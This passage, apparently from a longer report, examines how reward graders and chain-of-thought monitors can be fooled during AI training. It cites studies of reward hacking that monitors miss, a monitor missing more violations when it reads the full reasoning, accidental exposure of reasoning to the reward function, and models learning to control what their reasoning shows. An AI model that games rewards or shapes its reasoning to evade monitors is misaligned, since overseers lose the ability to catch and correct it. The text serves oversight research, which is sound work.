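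A monitor checks for misconduct, such as cheating on a task, whereas a grader's score determines the reward. If the monitor's verdicts also affect the reward, training can reinforce misconduct that the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works early in training may fail to detect cheating later. A developer can reduce this risk by having a separate monitor read the reasoning and keeping its verdicts out of the reward.

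Reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the monitor's verdict does not affect training. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another's actions for violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI's technical documentation does not give the number of cases or explain the increase. The institute noted that related models may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily allowed it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models.

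Other research that Exame describes found that reading the reasoning sometimes helped monitors catch problems they could not see in the actions. A developer could therefore have the monitor assess the actions alone first, then the actions with the reasoning, and investigate if either assessment raises an alarm. This would keep alarms that the reasoning might otherwise have suppressed, but it would also produce more false alarms.

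Hiding the chain of thought does not hide every explanation from the grader. In the contract example, the grader would still read a final response that cites clause 14 for the wrong notice period. To prevent this argument from influencing the grader, the developer would have to grade the answer without that citation or check the clause independently. If the grader then approved the answer for a bad reason, it would have no way to notice.

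Hiding useful reasoning can also make a grader worse at catching wrong answers. In Tu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers when it could read the reasoning behind them. The benefit of hiding the reasoning depends on the grader, the model being graded and how much other evidence the grader has, so a developer should run the show-or-hide test on the grader too.

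Anthropic intended to hide models' reasoning from the reward function but did not always succeed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains. Exposure allows training to reshape the reasoning but does not show how much it did. Developers could look for such errors by putting a distinctive string in some chains of thought and searching for it in the grader's input.

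Even a perfect barrier would not guarantee that a model's reasoning stays informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. Better base models can also solve more without writing out their reasoning. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but the OpenAI team concludes from them that monitoring will become harder as models become more capable.

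### What laboratories disclose

Some laboratories publish detailed research on AI help for raters, such as Jain and colleagues' experiments at Google DeepMind. But readers cannot tell from these experiments which display Google uses when it collects ratings for training, or how many of those ratings involve AI help.

The recent statements from OpenAI and the incidents at Anthropic concern automated graders and monitors. For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A developer can do this well and still show its human raters persuasive explanations in the responses they compare.

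For outsiders to judge the risk to human ratings, a laboratory would need to disclose what raters see before they decide, what share of ratings involve an AI assistant, and whether that assistant is related to the model being rated. It would also need to report the false and true approval rates with and without explanations, and the number of answers behind each rate. An overall rate of agreement with experts would be much less informative, because raters who approved everything would still score well if most of the answers were correct.
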